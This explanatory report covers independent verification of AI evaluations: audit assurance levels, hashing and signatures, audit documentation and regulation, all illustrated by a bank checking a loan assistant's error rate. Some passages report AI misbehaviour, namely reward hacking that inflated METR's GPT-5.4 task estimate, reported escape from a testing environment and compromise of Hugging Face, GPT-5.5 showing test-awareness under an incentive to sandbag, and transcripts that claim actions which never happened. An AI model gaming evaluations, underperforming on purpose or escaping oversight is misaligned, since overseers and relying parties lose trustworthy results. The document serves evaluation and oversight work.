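# Independent verification of AI evaluations

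## What an evaluation claims and how it can be wrong

An AI evaluation is a planned test of an AI system that ends in a reported result. Buyers, regulators, insurers and risk officers base decisions on these results, and most of them never watch the test. Independent verification is a check of the result by an outsider who did not run the test and who may trust neither the people who ran it nor the company that built the system. The practice is young. NIST, the US standards agency, described consistent practices for valid and reproducible AI evaluations as "only beginning to emerge" in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a call for comments that ran until March 2026.

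A hypothetical bank must decide whether to approve an AI assistant that answers customers' questions about loans. A software company, the developer, built the assistant. An outside firm, the evaluator, asks it 500 loan questions and finds 6 answers with a material error, meaning a mistake serious enough to change what a customer pays or decides. The evaluator reports that the assistant meets the bank's 2% limit for such errors. The bank is the relying party because it will act on that claim.

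Six errors in 500 answers is a rate of 1.2%. If the bank compares that rate directly with the 2% limit, with no margin for chance, the limit allows ten errors. Five more errors would have turned the pass into a fail, so anything that could have kept five errors out of the count deserves the bank's attention.

### The steps behind the sentence

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members are nine countries and the European Union, published *Best Practice* (2026) as a guide for outside evaluators. The guide lists the steps of an evaluation in order: settle what the test is for, choose the test items, decide how to prompt and score, write the code, run it, and look for faults. The bank has only the finished report, so it has to work through these steps backwards.

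The evaluator wrote that report and chose what went into it. The bank trusts that the evaluator did not pick the best of several runs or leave out awkward questions, and that nobody toned down a finding. Published information seldom shows whether that trust is justified. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for outside audits of the leading AI companies, notes that outsiders can rarely learn the precise conditions of a test, or whether anyone softened or withheld negative findings.

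A rubric is the written set of rules for scoring each answer. The bank's rubric might count a wrong interest rate or an omitted early-repayment fee as a material error, but not a clumsy phrase. With 500 answers to score, the evaluator may well have used a model grader, an AI model that applies the rubric instead of a person. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, an engineering guide from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, warns that a model grader can score the same answer differently on different occasions and needs to be calibrated against human graders. The bank is relying on someone having done that calibration. If the grader caught only half of the material errors, the report would show 6 when the true count was 12, or 2.4% of the answers.

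The grader worked from transcripts, which are full records of what the system received and produced in each test case, including any calls to other software. The bank trusts that the saved files are the ones the run produced, complete and unedited. Even if they are, they can mislead. In Anthropic's example, a flight-booking assistant's transcript may end by confirming a booking when the database holds no reservation. If the loan assistant can also submit applications, the evaluator has to check the bank's own systems as well as the transcripts.

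An evaluation's result also depends on the harness, which is the set of prompts, tools, memory, retries and control code through which the evaluator runs the model. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) treats the harness as part of the result, because a model that never finishes a long task in a simple harness may finish it in one that saves progress and retries failed steps. Performance can also depend on how many tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes) the model is allowed to use. In cyberattack exercises that OpenAI cites, performance improved by up to 59% when the UK AI Security Institute raised the limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens. If a harness put each loan question to the assistant three times and kept the best answer, the measured error rate would be lower than the one customers experience.

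The bank also trusts that the evaluator tested the same assistant it is about to approve, but a matching product name does not guarantee this. The International Network asks evaluators to record the model version, the provider, the exact version of the test code and all relevant settings. It adds that two providers may serve the same underlying model with materially different capabilities. A loan assistant's instructions and the price lists it consults can also change while its name stays the same.

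Evaluators should write the rubric first, but sometimes do not. Anthropic's standard for a good test item is that two experts in the field would independently reach the same verdict on it. Suppose the assistant quotes last month's interest rate and adds that rates may change. If the rubric does not cover that case, the scorer has to make up a rule, and the bank cannot tell from the figure of 6 how the scorer judged the answer.

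### Four sources of a false result

A wrong figure can enter at any of these steps, and the remedy depends on who or what put it there.

The evaluator may want a favorable result. A firm that the developer pays for the test, and that hopes for another contract, has a reason to score doubtful answers generously. To address this risk, Brundage and colleagues call for disclosure of financial ties, terms that stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, and waiting periods for staff who move between auditing and the AI industry.

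A developer may submit a different model for evaluation from the one it releases. Meta released its Llama 4 language models in April 2025 with strong published scores. Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, later admitted that "results were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks, according to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*. One of the affected rankings came from LMArena, a site where users vote between pairs of answers. The votes were real, but they were for a different model from the one readers thought they were comparing. In a statement that Willison (2025) reproduces, LMArena wrote that Meta should have made it clearer that the version on the site was customised for human preference.

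A tested system can distort its own result. One way is reward hacking, which means scoring well through a shortcut the evaluator did not intend. According to OpenAI, the non-profit evaluator METR first estimated that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 could complete tasks that take humans about 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that some of the successes came from reward hacking, and without those the estimate fell to about 6 hours. Systems that act on computers can go further. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* mentions reports that OpenAI models escaped their testing environment and compromised Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

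A system may also behave differently because the situation looks like a test. Apollo Research, another evaluator, gave GPT-5.5 reason to believe that high scores might block its deployment, which created an incentive to fail deliberately. The model still answered correctly. But its reasoning traces, the records of its intermediate steps, showed at least moderate signs that it was aware of an alignment test in 52% of those samples and in none of the comparison samples. This makes its good behaviour harder to interpret, and the International Network cautions that a model may recognise a test without any sign of it in the text. Even without scheming, a loan assistant might answer neat, exam-like questions more carefully than a worried customer's rambling message.

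Honest mistakes can make an evaluation's score very wrong, even when nobody has a motive to distort it. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, which tests whether an AI agent can reproduce published computations. A researcher at the company then found several faults, including a grader that rejected "96.12" because it expected "96.124991…". After fixes and a switch to a less restrictive harness, the model scored 95%. Errors can also inflate scores. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) describes an agent that does nothing and still scores 38% on the airline part of τ-bench, a customer-service test. Some of the tasks require the agent to refuse a request and leave the database unchanged, so an agent that does nothing passes them.

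Software around the grader can fail without warning. Liu (2026), in *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards*, examined a general-purpose agent that trailed a specialised one by 13 points on airline tasks. The general agent often ended its conversations in a way that didn't trigger grading, so only about half of its episodes received a score, and the software recorded the rest as failures. In the bank's case the opposite default would be the dangerous one, because if the software recorded ungraded answers as "no error found", a hundred of them would look like a hundred good answers. A margin of five answers is small compared with shifts of this size.

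### Which safeguard answers which doubt

Independent evaluators with nothing to gain from a pass have less reason to decide close calls in the developer's favour. Brundage and colleagues add that outsiders bring scepticism to a team that may have become overconfident. But independence does not ensure that evaluators are careful, or prevent a developer from giving them the wrong system. LMArena was not part of Meta, yet it ranked the customised model. Liu found errors even in two leaderboards that Liu described as carefully maintained.

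An evaluator might also change the criteria after seeing the results. Suppose it first counts 13 material errors, then decides that an outdated fee is not material, which lowers the count to 6. The new rule may be sensible, but the bank needs to know that it came after the answers. Preregistration makes such changes visible. Before anyone knows the results, the evaluator records the questions, the methods and the decision rule (the rule that turns scores into pass or fail), with a date that others can check.

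To make such a record checkable, the evaluator can use a hash, a short fingerprint that a standard calculation produces from a file. NIST's *FIPS 180-4*, the US standard for these calculations, states that any change to a message will, with very high probability, change the fingerprint. Take a file that holds nothing but the character 2, for a limit of 2%. Under SHA-256, a common method from that standard, its hash starts like this:

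| Content of the file | First eight characters of the hash |
|---|---|
| 2 | d4735e3a |
| 3 | 4e074085 |

If the bank recorded the first value in March and receives a file in June that produces the second value, the file is not the one from March. The hash does not show who changed it or which version is the better rule.

An evaluator can use a hash to make a commitment, which fixes the content of a test before it is run. The evaluator gives the bank the hash of the rubric and the 500 questions, keeps the files private so that the developer cannot prepare for them, and hands them over after the test. The bank then recalculates the hash and checks that it matches. If the content were very short, such as a single digit, anyone could hash every possibility and look for a match, so whoever makes a commitment normally adds a long random string to the content before hashing it and discloses the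 string at the end. A matching hash shows that the files have not changed, but a bad criterion, such as the τ-bench rule that rewarded doing nothing, would pass the same check.

Records that reveal tampering extend the same protection to what happened during and after the run. If the evaluator hashes every transcript and score file as the run ends and lodges the hashes with the bank, later edits will be detectable. (For long records, engineers link the hashes in chains or trees.) A hash doesn't identify who made it, so the evaluator also adds a digital signature, using a secret key. Others can check the signature with the matching public key. According to NIST's *Digital Signatures*, a signature gives assurance that the claimed person signed the information and that nobody modified it afterwards. NIST's *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* explains that a signature also serves as evidence to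 a third party, because the signer cannot easily disown it later.

Evaluation software does not always provide this. *The Evaluation Context Protocol (ECP)* (2026), a proposed common format for tests of AI agents, acknowledges that its current release produces unsigned files "that any party in the chain could edit", and lists hashes and signed reports as planned work. It calls the ability to match a published result to the agent version and test specification behind it the minimum precondition for independent auditing. Meeting that precondition does not show that the result is real, because a signature protects a transcript from later edits but an evaluator can sign an invented transcript as easily as a real one.

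Third-party reconstruction, in which an outsider works out the result again from the saved records, is the safeguard best suited to honest error. Liu did this using only published files, without rerunning either agent. Grading the neglected half of the conversations under the benchmark's own rule closed the overall gap between the two agents. For the bank, a reviewer would count the transcripts, confirm that each of the 500 has a score, reapply the rubric and check whether the result is 6.

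That reviewer can also make mistakes. Liu found that re-grading saved transcripts with a newer version of the grading software amounts to a new measurement. In one case, a faulty check misread four files and cut their scores by 59 to 82 points without printing an error message. Reconstruction also depends on the original records. If the evaluator ran 520 questions and deleted the 20 with the worst answers before anyone hashed the records, a flawless reconstruction will return 1.2%. An earlier commitment to the full list of questions would reveal that some were missing, so the bank needs both safeguards.

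*A Unified Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy Large Language Models, Agentic AI* (2026) proposes combining several verification methods. Each submitted result would come with an evidence package of scores, settings and checks for leaked test items, which an independent evaluator would review before the result entered the shared pool. An independent evaluator would also rerun a 2% sample of submissions, covering every submitting organisation at least once per cycle. For the other 98%, readers would depend on the evidence package and its reviewer.

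## What auditors, regulators and risk officers ask for

These safeguards take time and money, so the bank should decide how sure it needs to be before asking for any of them. Suppose customers ask the assistant 100,000 loan questions a year. At the reported error rate of 1.2%, it would give 1,200 materially wrong answers, and at double that rate it would give 2,400. At an average of $50 to correct each one, the extra 1,200 would cost the bank $60,000 a year, and a check costing several times that would be hard to justify. A more expensive check is easier to justify if a wrong answer can lead a customer into a loan they cannot repay, or if the assistant can submit applications by itself.

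### Limited and reasonable assurance

Financial auditors settle at the start of a job how much assurance they will give. Assurance is the confidence that an independent examiner's conclusion gives its readers. For limited assurance, auditors mostly ask questions and look for figures that seem out of line, then report that nothing came to their attention that suggests the statement is wrong. For reasonable assurance, they test records and controls until the risk of a wrong conclusion is low, then give an opinion that the statement is right in all material respects. An audit of a company's annual accounts gives reasonable assurance, while a review of its quarterly figures normally gives limited assurance. Reasonable assurance is a high degree of confidence, but not a guarantee.

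To give the bank limited assurance, a reviewer might read the evaluator's report, interview its staff and find no reason to doubt the figure of 6 errors. To give reasonable assurance, the reviewer would rescore answers, confirm which system the evaluator tested, and state an opinion that 6 of the 500 answers contained a material error under the rubric. A developer could advertise either as "independently reviewed", so the bank should agree the level of assurance in writing before the work starts.

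### Four levels for AI audits

Brundage and colleagues adapt this idea to audits of the leading AI companies. They propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) and give cost estimates that they call very uncertain.

| Level | Length of the work | What the auditors can see | Estimated cost | Readiness, as judged in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Answers from several versions of the model, with safety filters on or off; a little internal information | $300,000 to $600,000 | Possible already |
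| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Some of the internals of key systems; samples of logs and training data; safety documents; past incidents; staff in several departments | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026, with investment |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | The full internals of every model; training data; detailed logs; any process or decision | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027, with investment |
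| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | All of that, plus tamper-evident logs across the company's computers and short-notice visits to its sites | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027, with investment |

AAL-1 auditors run their own private tests, try to get past the safeguards and interview key staff, but they take the company's statements largely at face value. They can find a dangerous ability that shows up under standard tests, but they are likely to miss one that only skilled prompting brings out, and they cannot detect deliberate concealment. In Brundage and colleagues' example, the auditors conclude, in the negative wording of limited assurance, that a three-week evaluation found no evidence that the system can reliably assist with novel cyberattacks. Brundage and colleagues concede that some professions would not call this level of work an audit.

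From AAL-2 upwards, auditors draw their conclusions mainly from evidence they gather themselves. They repeat a sample of the company's own tests and look for sandbagging, a model's deliberate underperformance. They also develop statistical signatures of the model's behaviour to confirm that the company deploys the same model they audited. This work can expose carelessness and cherry-picked results, but it can still miss sophisticated fraud and problems in areas that nobody sampled. A typical conclusion would be that the auditors reproduced the company's capability tests and confirmed that it followed its own rule for release.

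AAL-3 auditors monitor the company for years and review big decisions as it makes them. Someone other than the company must pay them. They might conclude that the company has done no undisclosed training run above an agreed size. Compromised monitoring software, tampered hardware or collusion between several parties could still mislead them. Brundage and colleagues accept that a very sceptical reader would not rely on AAL-3 when the stakes are extreme.

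For AAL-4 they borrow from the verification of arms-control treaties, because they think governments may one day need to check an agreement on AI between the United States and China. Several audit teams with no shared dependencies would make unannounced inspections, take hardware samples apart to look for tampering, and offer bounties to whistleblowers. They would also use attestation, in which hardware or software signs a statement of exactly which code and data it ran. The teams might conclude that a company has kept to agreed limits on retraining its models, even allowing for attempts to cheat. They could still miss an evasion technique that the designers never thought of, or an unknown flaw in a well-studied cryptographic method.

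### Whether an evaluation can certify safety

Some evaluators doubt that the science of evaluation can support strong conclusions. In *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, the British government's AI Security Institute described the science as "too nascent for independent evaluations to act as a 'certification' function". It still considered independent tests worthwhile for checking companies' claims and encouraging better safety work.

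The institute's main difficulty was elicitation, which means drawing out everything a system can do. Users may later find a better prompt, train the model further or connect it to new software, and so unlock abilities the testers never saw. The institute wrote that it had a long way to go before it could claim to be close to finding everything a system can do. It also warned against making strong claims based on automated tests alone, because they do not mirror real use and graders make mistakes.

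The institute wrote this before February 2025, when it changed its name from the AI Safety Institute, and the statement is best read as its view at the time. The essay is still on its website with a note about the new name, but that is weak evidence of what the institute thinks after almost two more years of testing.

Graded assurance is a partial reply, because an auditor who works at a stated level claims less than a certifier does. The AAL-1 example gives the length of the test and the kind of access, and reports only that the auditors found no evidence of a certain ability, not that the system is safe. Brundage and colleagues argue that explicit levels help readers see which assumptions remain untested. The institute also graded its own testing, using quick automated tests to decide where to spend several weeks on expert attacks and studies with human users. But these qualifications get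 lost when a developer announces that it has "passed an AAL-1 audit", which makes a cautious finding sound like a certificate.

The institute's objection is also stronger against claims about what a system cannot do than against claims about what it usually does. To say that a system cannot help with a cyberattack, an auditor has to know that no better prompt would get it to help. The bank's claim is about how the assistant usually responds when customers ask about loans, which a good sample of questions can measure. Test questions that differ from those customers ask are therefore a bigger risk for the bank than hidden abilities.

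### A file that a stranger can follow

Whatever level the bank chooses, the reviewer will need records. Financial auditors have a test for whether records are good enough. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) regulates the auditors of companies listed in the United States. Its audit documentation standard, *AS 1215*, requires a file from which "an experienced auditor, having no previous connection with the engagement" can understand the work, its results and its conclusions. That auditor must also be able to tell who did the work, who reviewed it, and when. The international equivalent, ISA 230, sets almost the same test. In its background notes, the PCAOB traces the idea to the documentation rules for US government audits.

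The PCAOB considers someone "experienced" if they have a reasonable understanding of auditing and have studied the company's industry. For the loan assistant, that would be someone who understands both AI evaluations and consumer lending, so the bank may need two people.

Most of the PCAOB's requirements carry over to an AI evaluation with little change:

| What the PCAOB wants in an audit file | What the file on the 500 loan questions should hold |
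|---|---|
| The nature, timing and extent of the work | The test plan, the rubric, the decision rule, the exact version of the assistant, the harness and its settings, and the dates of the run |
| The evidence and the results | All 500 questions and transcripts, with a score and a reason for each |
| Who did each piece of work, who reviewed it, and when | The names of the people who wrote the rubric, ran the test and settled doubtful cases; the version of any model grader and the comparison with human scorers |
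| Which items the auditor inspected | The pool that the questions came from and the rule for choosing them |
| Information that contradicts the conclusion | Abandoned runs, excluded questions, and answers on which scorers disagreed |
| Significant findings and the response to them | A summary of the six errors, any software faults, and any change to the rubric |

The requirement to keep contradicting information may be the most valuable of these, because evaluators have an incentive to leave it out. If one scorer thought an answer's use of last month's interest rate was a material error and a colleague overruled them, the file should show the disagreement and how the team resolved it. The PCAOB also expects fuller records where the work involves more judgement. By that principle, a borderline answer needs a longer note than an obviously correct one.

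Auditors can record how they selected a sample briefly, as long as they are precise. The PCAOB's example is every 40th sales invoice, starting at number 452. Similarly, a reviewer who rescored every tenth transcript, starting at number 7, could write down just that, and anyone could pull the same 50 transcripts.

The PCAOB does not accept a spoken explanation as sufficient evidence that work was done. A ticked and initialled checklist also needs supporting documents, according to its background notes. If the evaluator says it calibrated its model grader, the bank should expect to see the human scores next to the grader's.

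Auditors must assemble the final file within 14 days of releasing their report and keep it for seven years. After the file closes, they may add to it but not delete anything, and they must record a date, a name and a reason for each addition. AI evaluators could adopt all of these rules now. The rules would let an outsider recognize a poor evaluation from its file, though they would not prevent one.

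### What current rules require

No rule now in force requires the bank to obtain such a file for its assistant, but several regulators and standards bodies have described some of what it should contain.

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, goes furthest on outside testing. Developers of the most capable models can sign it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. In Appendix 3 of its safety and security chapter, signatories promise to make their model evaluations valid and reproducible. Besides running their own tests, they promise to have qualified independent evaluators test their models for systemic risks, meaning large-scale harms such as help with building biological weapons. They may skip the outside test only if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if they searched early for qualified evaluators and failed to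 appoint any.

The code also requires evaluators to have expertise in the relevant risk, technical skill and adequate information security, and to agree to protect commercial secrets. The developer must give them enough access, information and time, and may not store or analyse the inputs and outputs of their tests without express permission. A similar term in the bank's contract would help to keep the 500 questions private. The code will seldom apply to a product like the loan assistant, because it covers large-scale risks in the underlying model rather than errors such as wrong interest rates.

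From 2011, risk officers at US banks worked from SR 11-7, a Federal Reserve letter on managing the risk that a quantitative model is wrong or misused. Three federal agencies replaced it on 17 April 2026, according to the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The new text, the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, excludes generative and agentic AI because such models are "novel and rapidly evolving". It therefore does not cover a generative AI assistant that answers customers. The agencies leave each bank to determine the right controls for such systems through its own risk management practices.

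The guidance is mild even for the models it covers. The agencies expect it to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and say they will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it. They can still act if poor management of model risk leads to unsafe practices or a breach of the law. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, withdrew its older bulletins on model risk when the guidance was issued. The three agencies plan to ask the public for information on how banks use generative and agentic AI.

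Two ideas in the guidance are still useful for the loan assistant. The first is "effective challenge", the Federal Reserve's term for critical analysis by people with the expertise to find faults, the independence to report them and the standing to get them fixed. A junior analyst who spots a flawed rubric but cannot delay the launch does not provide effective challenge. The second is that validating an outside supplier's product is an important part of managing the risk, even though the agencies accept that the supplier may withhold its code and data.

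The gap for generative AI lasted about six months, until the OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026) gave the agency's examiners a framework in November 2026 for judging how banks use AI, which the US government now calls "super intelligence". It names customer service as one such use and groups its sixteen topics under purpose, risk, control, oversight, resilience and assurance. The assurance group includes testing, documentation, suppliers and independent challenge. Examiners may give more weight to the consequences of failure, the system's power to act and the degree of human oversight than to how advanced the system is. In the OCC's example, a simple program that can start transactions could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff draft documents.

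Banks do not have to meet the OCC's supervisory framework or assess themselves against it (Newsroom America, *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use*, 2026), but it shows what an examiner may ask about. Morrison Foerster's law firm summary, *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), notes that a bank may document what a system is for, what data it can reach, what actions it can take and when a person should step in, both before launch and after any material change. Pape's *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (2026) reports that the umbrella group for state agencies, which supervise about 79% of US banks, has also published questions, documents and risk tiers for examiners to use.

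ISO/IEC 17025 is the international standard for the competence of testing laboratories, whatever they test. It requires a laboratory to keep records that would allow someone to repeat the work under conditions as close as possible to the original, and to document the decision rule it applied when it declares a pass or a fail. Both requirements fit an AI evaluator well. ISO/IEC 42006 applies to firms that certify a company's AI management system under another standard, ISO/IEC 42001. If the developer shows the bank a 42001 certificate, the bank learns that the company has organised procedures for managing AI, but not whether the assistant quotes the right early-repayment fee.

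### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a two-page document that calls for four layers of control. The companies are to monitor what their models can do and whether they behave as intended, and an internal team is to check that this monitoring works. An independent outside "auditor or evaluator" is to assess the controls, and a board committee is to receive reports from everyone involved. The accord creates no new regulatory requirements, but Trump called it morally binding.

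The first deadlines came on 3 December, after officials met with the companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX). According to the White House statement in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, each company is to form its internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026. Minimum internal standards for the controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies will "aim" to have the board committee meet by then.

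Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The reported terms also do not set a level of assurance, specify what the auditors may see, define independence or require anyone to publish the findings. A company could apparently keep its promise with either a three-week review at AAL-1 or a permanent team at AAL-3, and outsiders would hear "external auditor" in both cases. The bank may well be using an assistant built on one of these companies' models. From an audit under the accord, the bank would learn something about the controls around that model, but not about the assistant's loan answers.

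### What the bank should demand

None of the four AALs fits the loan assistant exactly. Higher levels provide deeper evidence but also widen the scope from one system to the whole company. The bank needs deep evidence about one number for one product, and doesn't need an inventory of the developer's computing hardware. But an AAL-1 review would rely too much on the developer, because the auditors would accept its word on which system they tested.

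The bank could sensibly ask for a short, narrow review on the scale of AAL-1, plus three checks from AAL-2. The reviewer would confirm that the tested assistant is the one customers will use, repeat part of the scoring, and look for omitted unfavourable results. In accountants' terms, the bank would want reasonable assurance on the error count and the identity of the system, but could accept limited assurance on the developer's internal procedures. The review should cost well below the estimates for frontier companies, since it covers 500 answers and no training runs. If the bank later lets the assistant submit applications, it should ask for more, following the OCC's reasoning that risk grows with the power to act.

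To support that request, the bank should obtain five documents:

- **A statement of purpose**, which the bank writes itself. It lists the questions the assistant may answer, the systems it can reach and the cases that go to a member of staff.
- **The evaluator's file**, with the contents set out in the table above.
- **A signed statement from the developer** that identifies the assistant's version, the underlying model, its instructions and the price lists it consults, and that promises notice of any change.
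- **The developer's other test results and incident records** for the same product, including the bad ones.
- **The reviewer's report**, which gives the level of assurance, the work that the reviewer repeated and the statements that the reviewer took on trust.

The reviewer's report also needs an expiry condition. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to state the assumptions behind their findings, and want the findings to lapse automatically when an assumption fails, since a conclusion about an AI system can become misleading within days or weeks. For the bank, a new underlying model or rewritten instructions would make the findings lapse. The reviewer should list these events in the report in advance, so that nobody has to argue after an update about whether the old figure of 1.2% still applies.

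## Choosing an independent evaluator and giving it access

Almost every organisation that tests AI systems calls itself independent. The bank cannot check that claim directly, but it can find out who signed the contract, who paid for the work and who had the right to edit the report.

### Questions with checkable answers

A developer that selects its own evaluator can choose the most lenient firm, or drop one after a bad result and hire another. The contract for the final test will not show whether it did either. A bank considering an AI loan assistant should therefore ask who else has tested it and what they found.

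Payment and the prospect of future work need to be assessed together. A fixed fee, due whatever the result, gives an evaluator little reason to shade one report, but the evaluator still has a reason to please the developer if it is likely to be hired again. Invoices don't show that prospect, so the bank has to use a proxy, such as the share of the evaluator's income that comes from the developer. Evaluators can also receive benefits other than money. METR, a non-profit evaluator, relies mainly on donations, takes no funding from AI companies and cannot accept gifts from employees of the leading ones. It does accept large amounts of free tokens from developers, which it uses for its own engineering as well as for evaluations. An evaluator in that position could lose this benefit if it offended a developer.

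Evaluators can easily declare shares in the developer and recent jobs there, but job talks with the developer are harder to discover because they leave no public trace unless someone is hired. One member of the METR team that worked at Anthropic in autumn 2026 had discussed a role with the company and turned down an offer. According to Bot Mutiny's news summary *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR disclosed this and had a colleague without this conflict of interest review that person's work.

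The bank also needs to know who chose the methods. A developer that could strike early-repayment fees from the list of test topics might remove most of its assistant's errors from the results without changing any scores. Control over publication can do as much damage, since a developer with a veto can ensure that outsiders see only good reports. Even a right to delay publication matters, because a critical report that comes out in September is of no use to the bank if it decides in June.

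Developers and evaluators have both begun to write down conditions for independent evaluation. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate and should not depend on it financially or operationally. The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluation organisations, has a standard, AEF-1, that covers independence, access and transparency in third-party evaluations. The bank can ask its evaluator whether it followed AEF-1 and which conditions, if any, it did not meet. The reported terms of the White House Accord do not define independence, so they do not help the bank check for it.

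### An experiment with auditors in Gujarat

Industrial pollution audits in India provide good evidence that these arrangements change what auditors report. The state of Gujarat requires its more polluting plants to submit an environmental audit every year, and each plant normally chooses and pays its own auditor. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan ran a two-year experiment there, described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

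"Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors" describes an experiment on 473 industrial plants in Gujarat, India. The researchers placed about half the plants, chosen at random, under new audit rules. Each of these plants was randomly assigned an auditor, who was paid a fixed fee from a central fund so that the plant could no longer reward a favorable report. Other technicians repeated the measurements at a random sample of sites, a step known as a back-check. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their figures were accurate.

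Under the ordinary system, auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the limit on particulates, the fine dust and soot in chimney smoke. The back-checks found that 59% did. Auditors under the new rules were 80% less likely to falsely report a plant as compliant. Auditors who worked under both systems at once were more truthful at the plants where the new rules applied, which suggests that the incentives made the difference, not the auditors' character. Pollution also fell at the plants under the new rules, by 0.21 standard deviations, or about a fifth of the typical spread between plants. Most of that fall came from the dirtiest plants.

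The economists changed several things at once, so the results do not show how much random assignment would have achieved without central payment or back-checks. A reformer who copies only the cheapest part cannot count on the same effect.

Emissions audits in Gujarat also differ from AI evaluations. A second technician can measure the same chimney's emissions and compare them with a legal limit, but nobody can call a loan answer wrong without a rubric. With a rubric, back-checks are easier for the bank than they were in Gujarat, because a saved transcript stays the same while a plant's emissions vary from day to day.

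Suppose the evaluator let 6 bad answers through, so the true count is 12 and the assistant should have failed. A back-checker who rescores 50 of the 500 transcripts, picked at random, has a 47% chance of drawing at least one of those 6. This is weak protection for a single bank. But if one body back-checked every evaluation this way, an evaluator that did this for four clients would have only an 8% chance of going undetected. Both figures assume the back-checker recognises an error when it comes up. Back-checks therefore deter best when an evaluator expects many of them.

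Random assignment needs a pool of qualified auditors. For loan questions, a banking association could probably list a dozen firms. For tests of whether a frontier model can carry out a cyberattack, the list may be too short for random selection to make much difference. The regulator in Gujarat could also punish the plants, while the bank can only refuse to buy. And the experiment dealt mainly with auditors who had reasons to ignore problems, so it offers little guidance on honest mistakes, such as a faulty grader.

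### Who should pay

If the developer pays the evaluator, it can arrange access quickly, and one test can serve all its customers. But this is the arrangement that failed in Gujarat. A fixed fee and a ban on repeat contracts would reduce the pressure on the evaluator to please the developer, but the ban would also mean replacing each evaluator just as it has learned how the system works.

A pooled fund prevents any single developer from punishing an evaluator by withholding its fee. A proposal in Tech Policy Press would have the frontier AI companies pay into a common AI Assessment Fund, because philanthropy, which has filled the funding gap so far, is in its view unpredictable and too small. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, would convene the founding members and provide the first money. The companies could still punish an evaluator collectively unless someone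 outside the industry decided who received the grants, as in Gujarat, where the plants had no say in the choice.

A government could instead collect a levy from developers, or pay evaluators out of taxes. Listed companies in the United States already pay a fee that supports the PCAOB, which regulates their auditors, although each company still hires and pays its own audit firm. Public money makes an evaluator less dependent on the developer but may make it dependent on a government that wants its national AI companies to do well. METR has both public and private supporters, including the UK's AI Security Institute, foundations and individuals, and it earns a small part of its income from a contract with the European AI Office.

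The bank could also pay for the test itself. A wrong result would hurt the bank, so it has more reason than the developer to want an accurate one. But the manager who promised to launch the assistant by spring may want a pass as much as the developer does, so the risk department should sign the contract, and the launch team should not be able to cancel it.

Cost is the other difficulty. If an evaluation costs $40,000 and 20 banks each commission one, the sector spends $800,000 to answer much the same question. If they share one evaluation, each pays $2,000. But every bank would prefer to wait until another has paid, and the banks may use the assistant with different instructions and price lists. A shared test of the common product, followed by a smaller test of each bank's version, would avoid most of the duplicated spending. The bank should then own the report. It also has the best chance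 of getting access to the developer's files if it commissions the evaluation before signing the contract to purchase the assistant.

### Strict separation and the shortage of experts

Gyges (2026) argues for strict separation in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that if METR had to meet the legal independence standard for accountants, it would probably have to withdraw from work on Anthropic. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would generally be considered to have a conflict of interest. Gyges also considers METR too small for the job and points out that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has.

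That last point matters because Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had likened embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks, in an essay that Gyges quotes. A bank cannot remove its supervisor after an unwelcome finding, whereas Anthropic can end METR's access, and no law obliges it to act on what METR reports. Gyges wrote in September 2026, a month before Anthropic announced the details of that access, but the announcement did not give METR a regulator's powers.

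Evaluators without ties to the industry are hard to find. People who can tell whether a frontier model is hiding an ability have often learned how by working at the companies that build such models, or alongside people who do. METR, which has worked with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, lists 27 technical staff on its website, besides its leadership. A rule that excluded everyone with a friend or former colleague in the industry would leave independent auditors who may not know what to look for. Anthropic says evaluators need both independence and expertise, including an understanding of how a model can fake good behaviour in a test.

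Developers tend to draw a less strict conclusion. The Frontier Model Forum (2025) describes outside assessments as a complement to internal ones, in which a company's own teams assess first a model's capabilities and then its safeguards. Outsiders may confirm a claim, add independence of method or supply missing expertise "where appropriate". That condition leaves much to the discretion of the companies, which are the Forum's members and would be subject to any stricter rule. The Forum's position is still somewhat reasonable, because an outsider who repeats a test the company has already done well adds less than one who brings knowledge the company lacks, for instance in biology.

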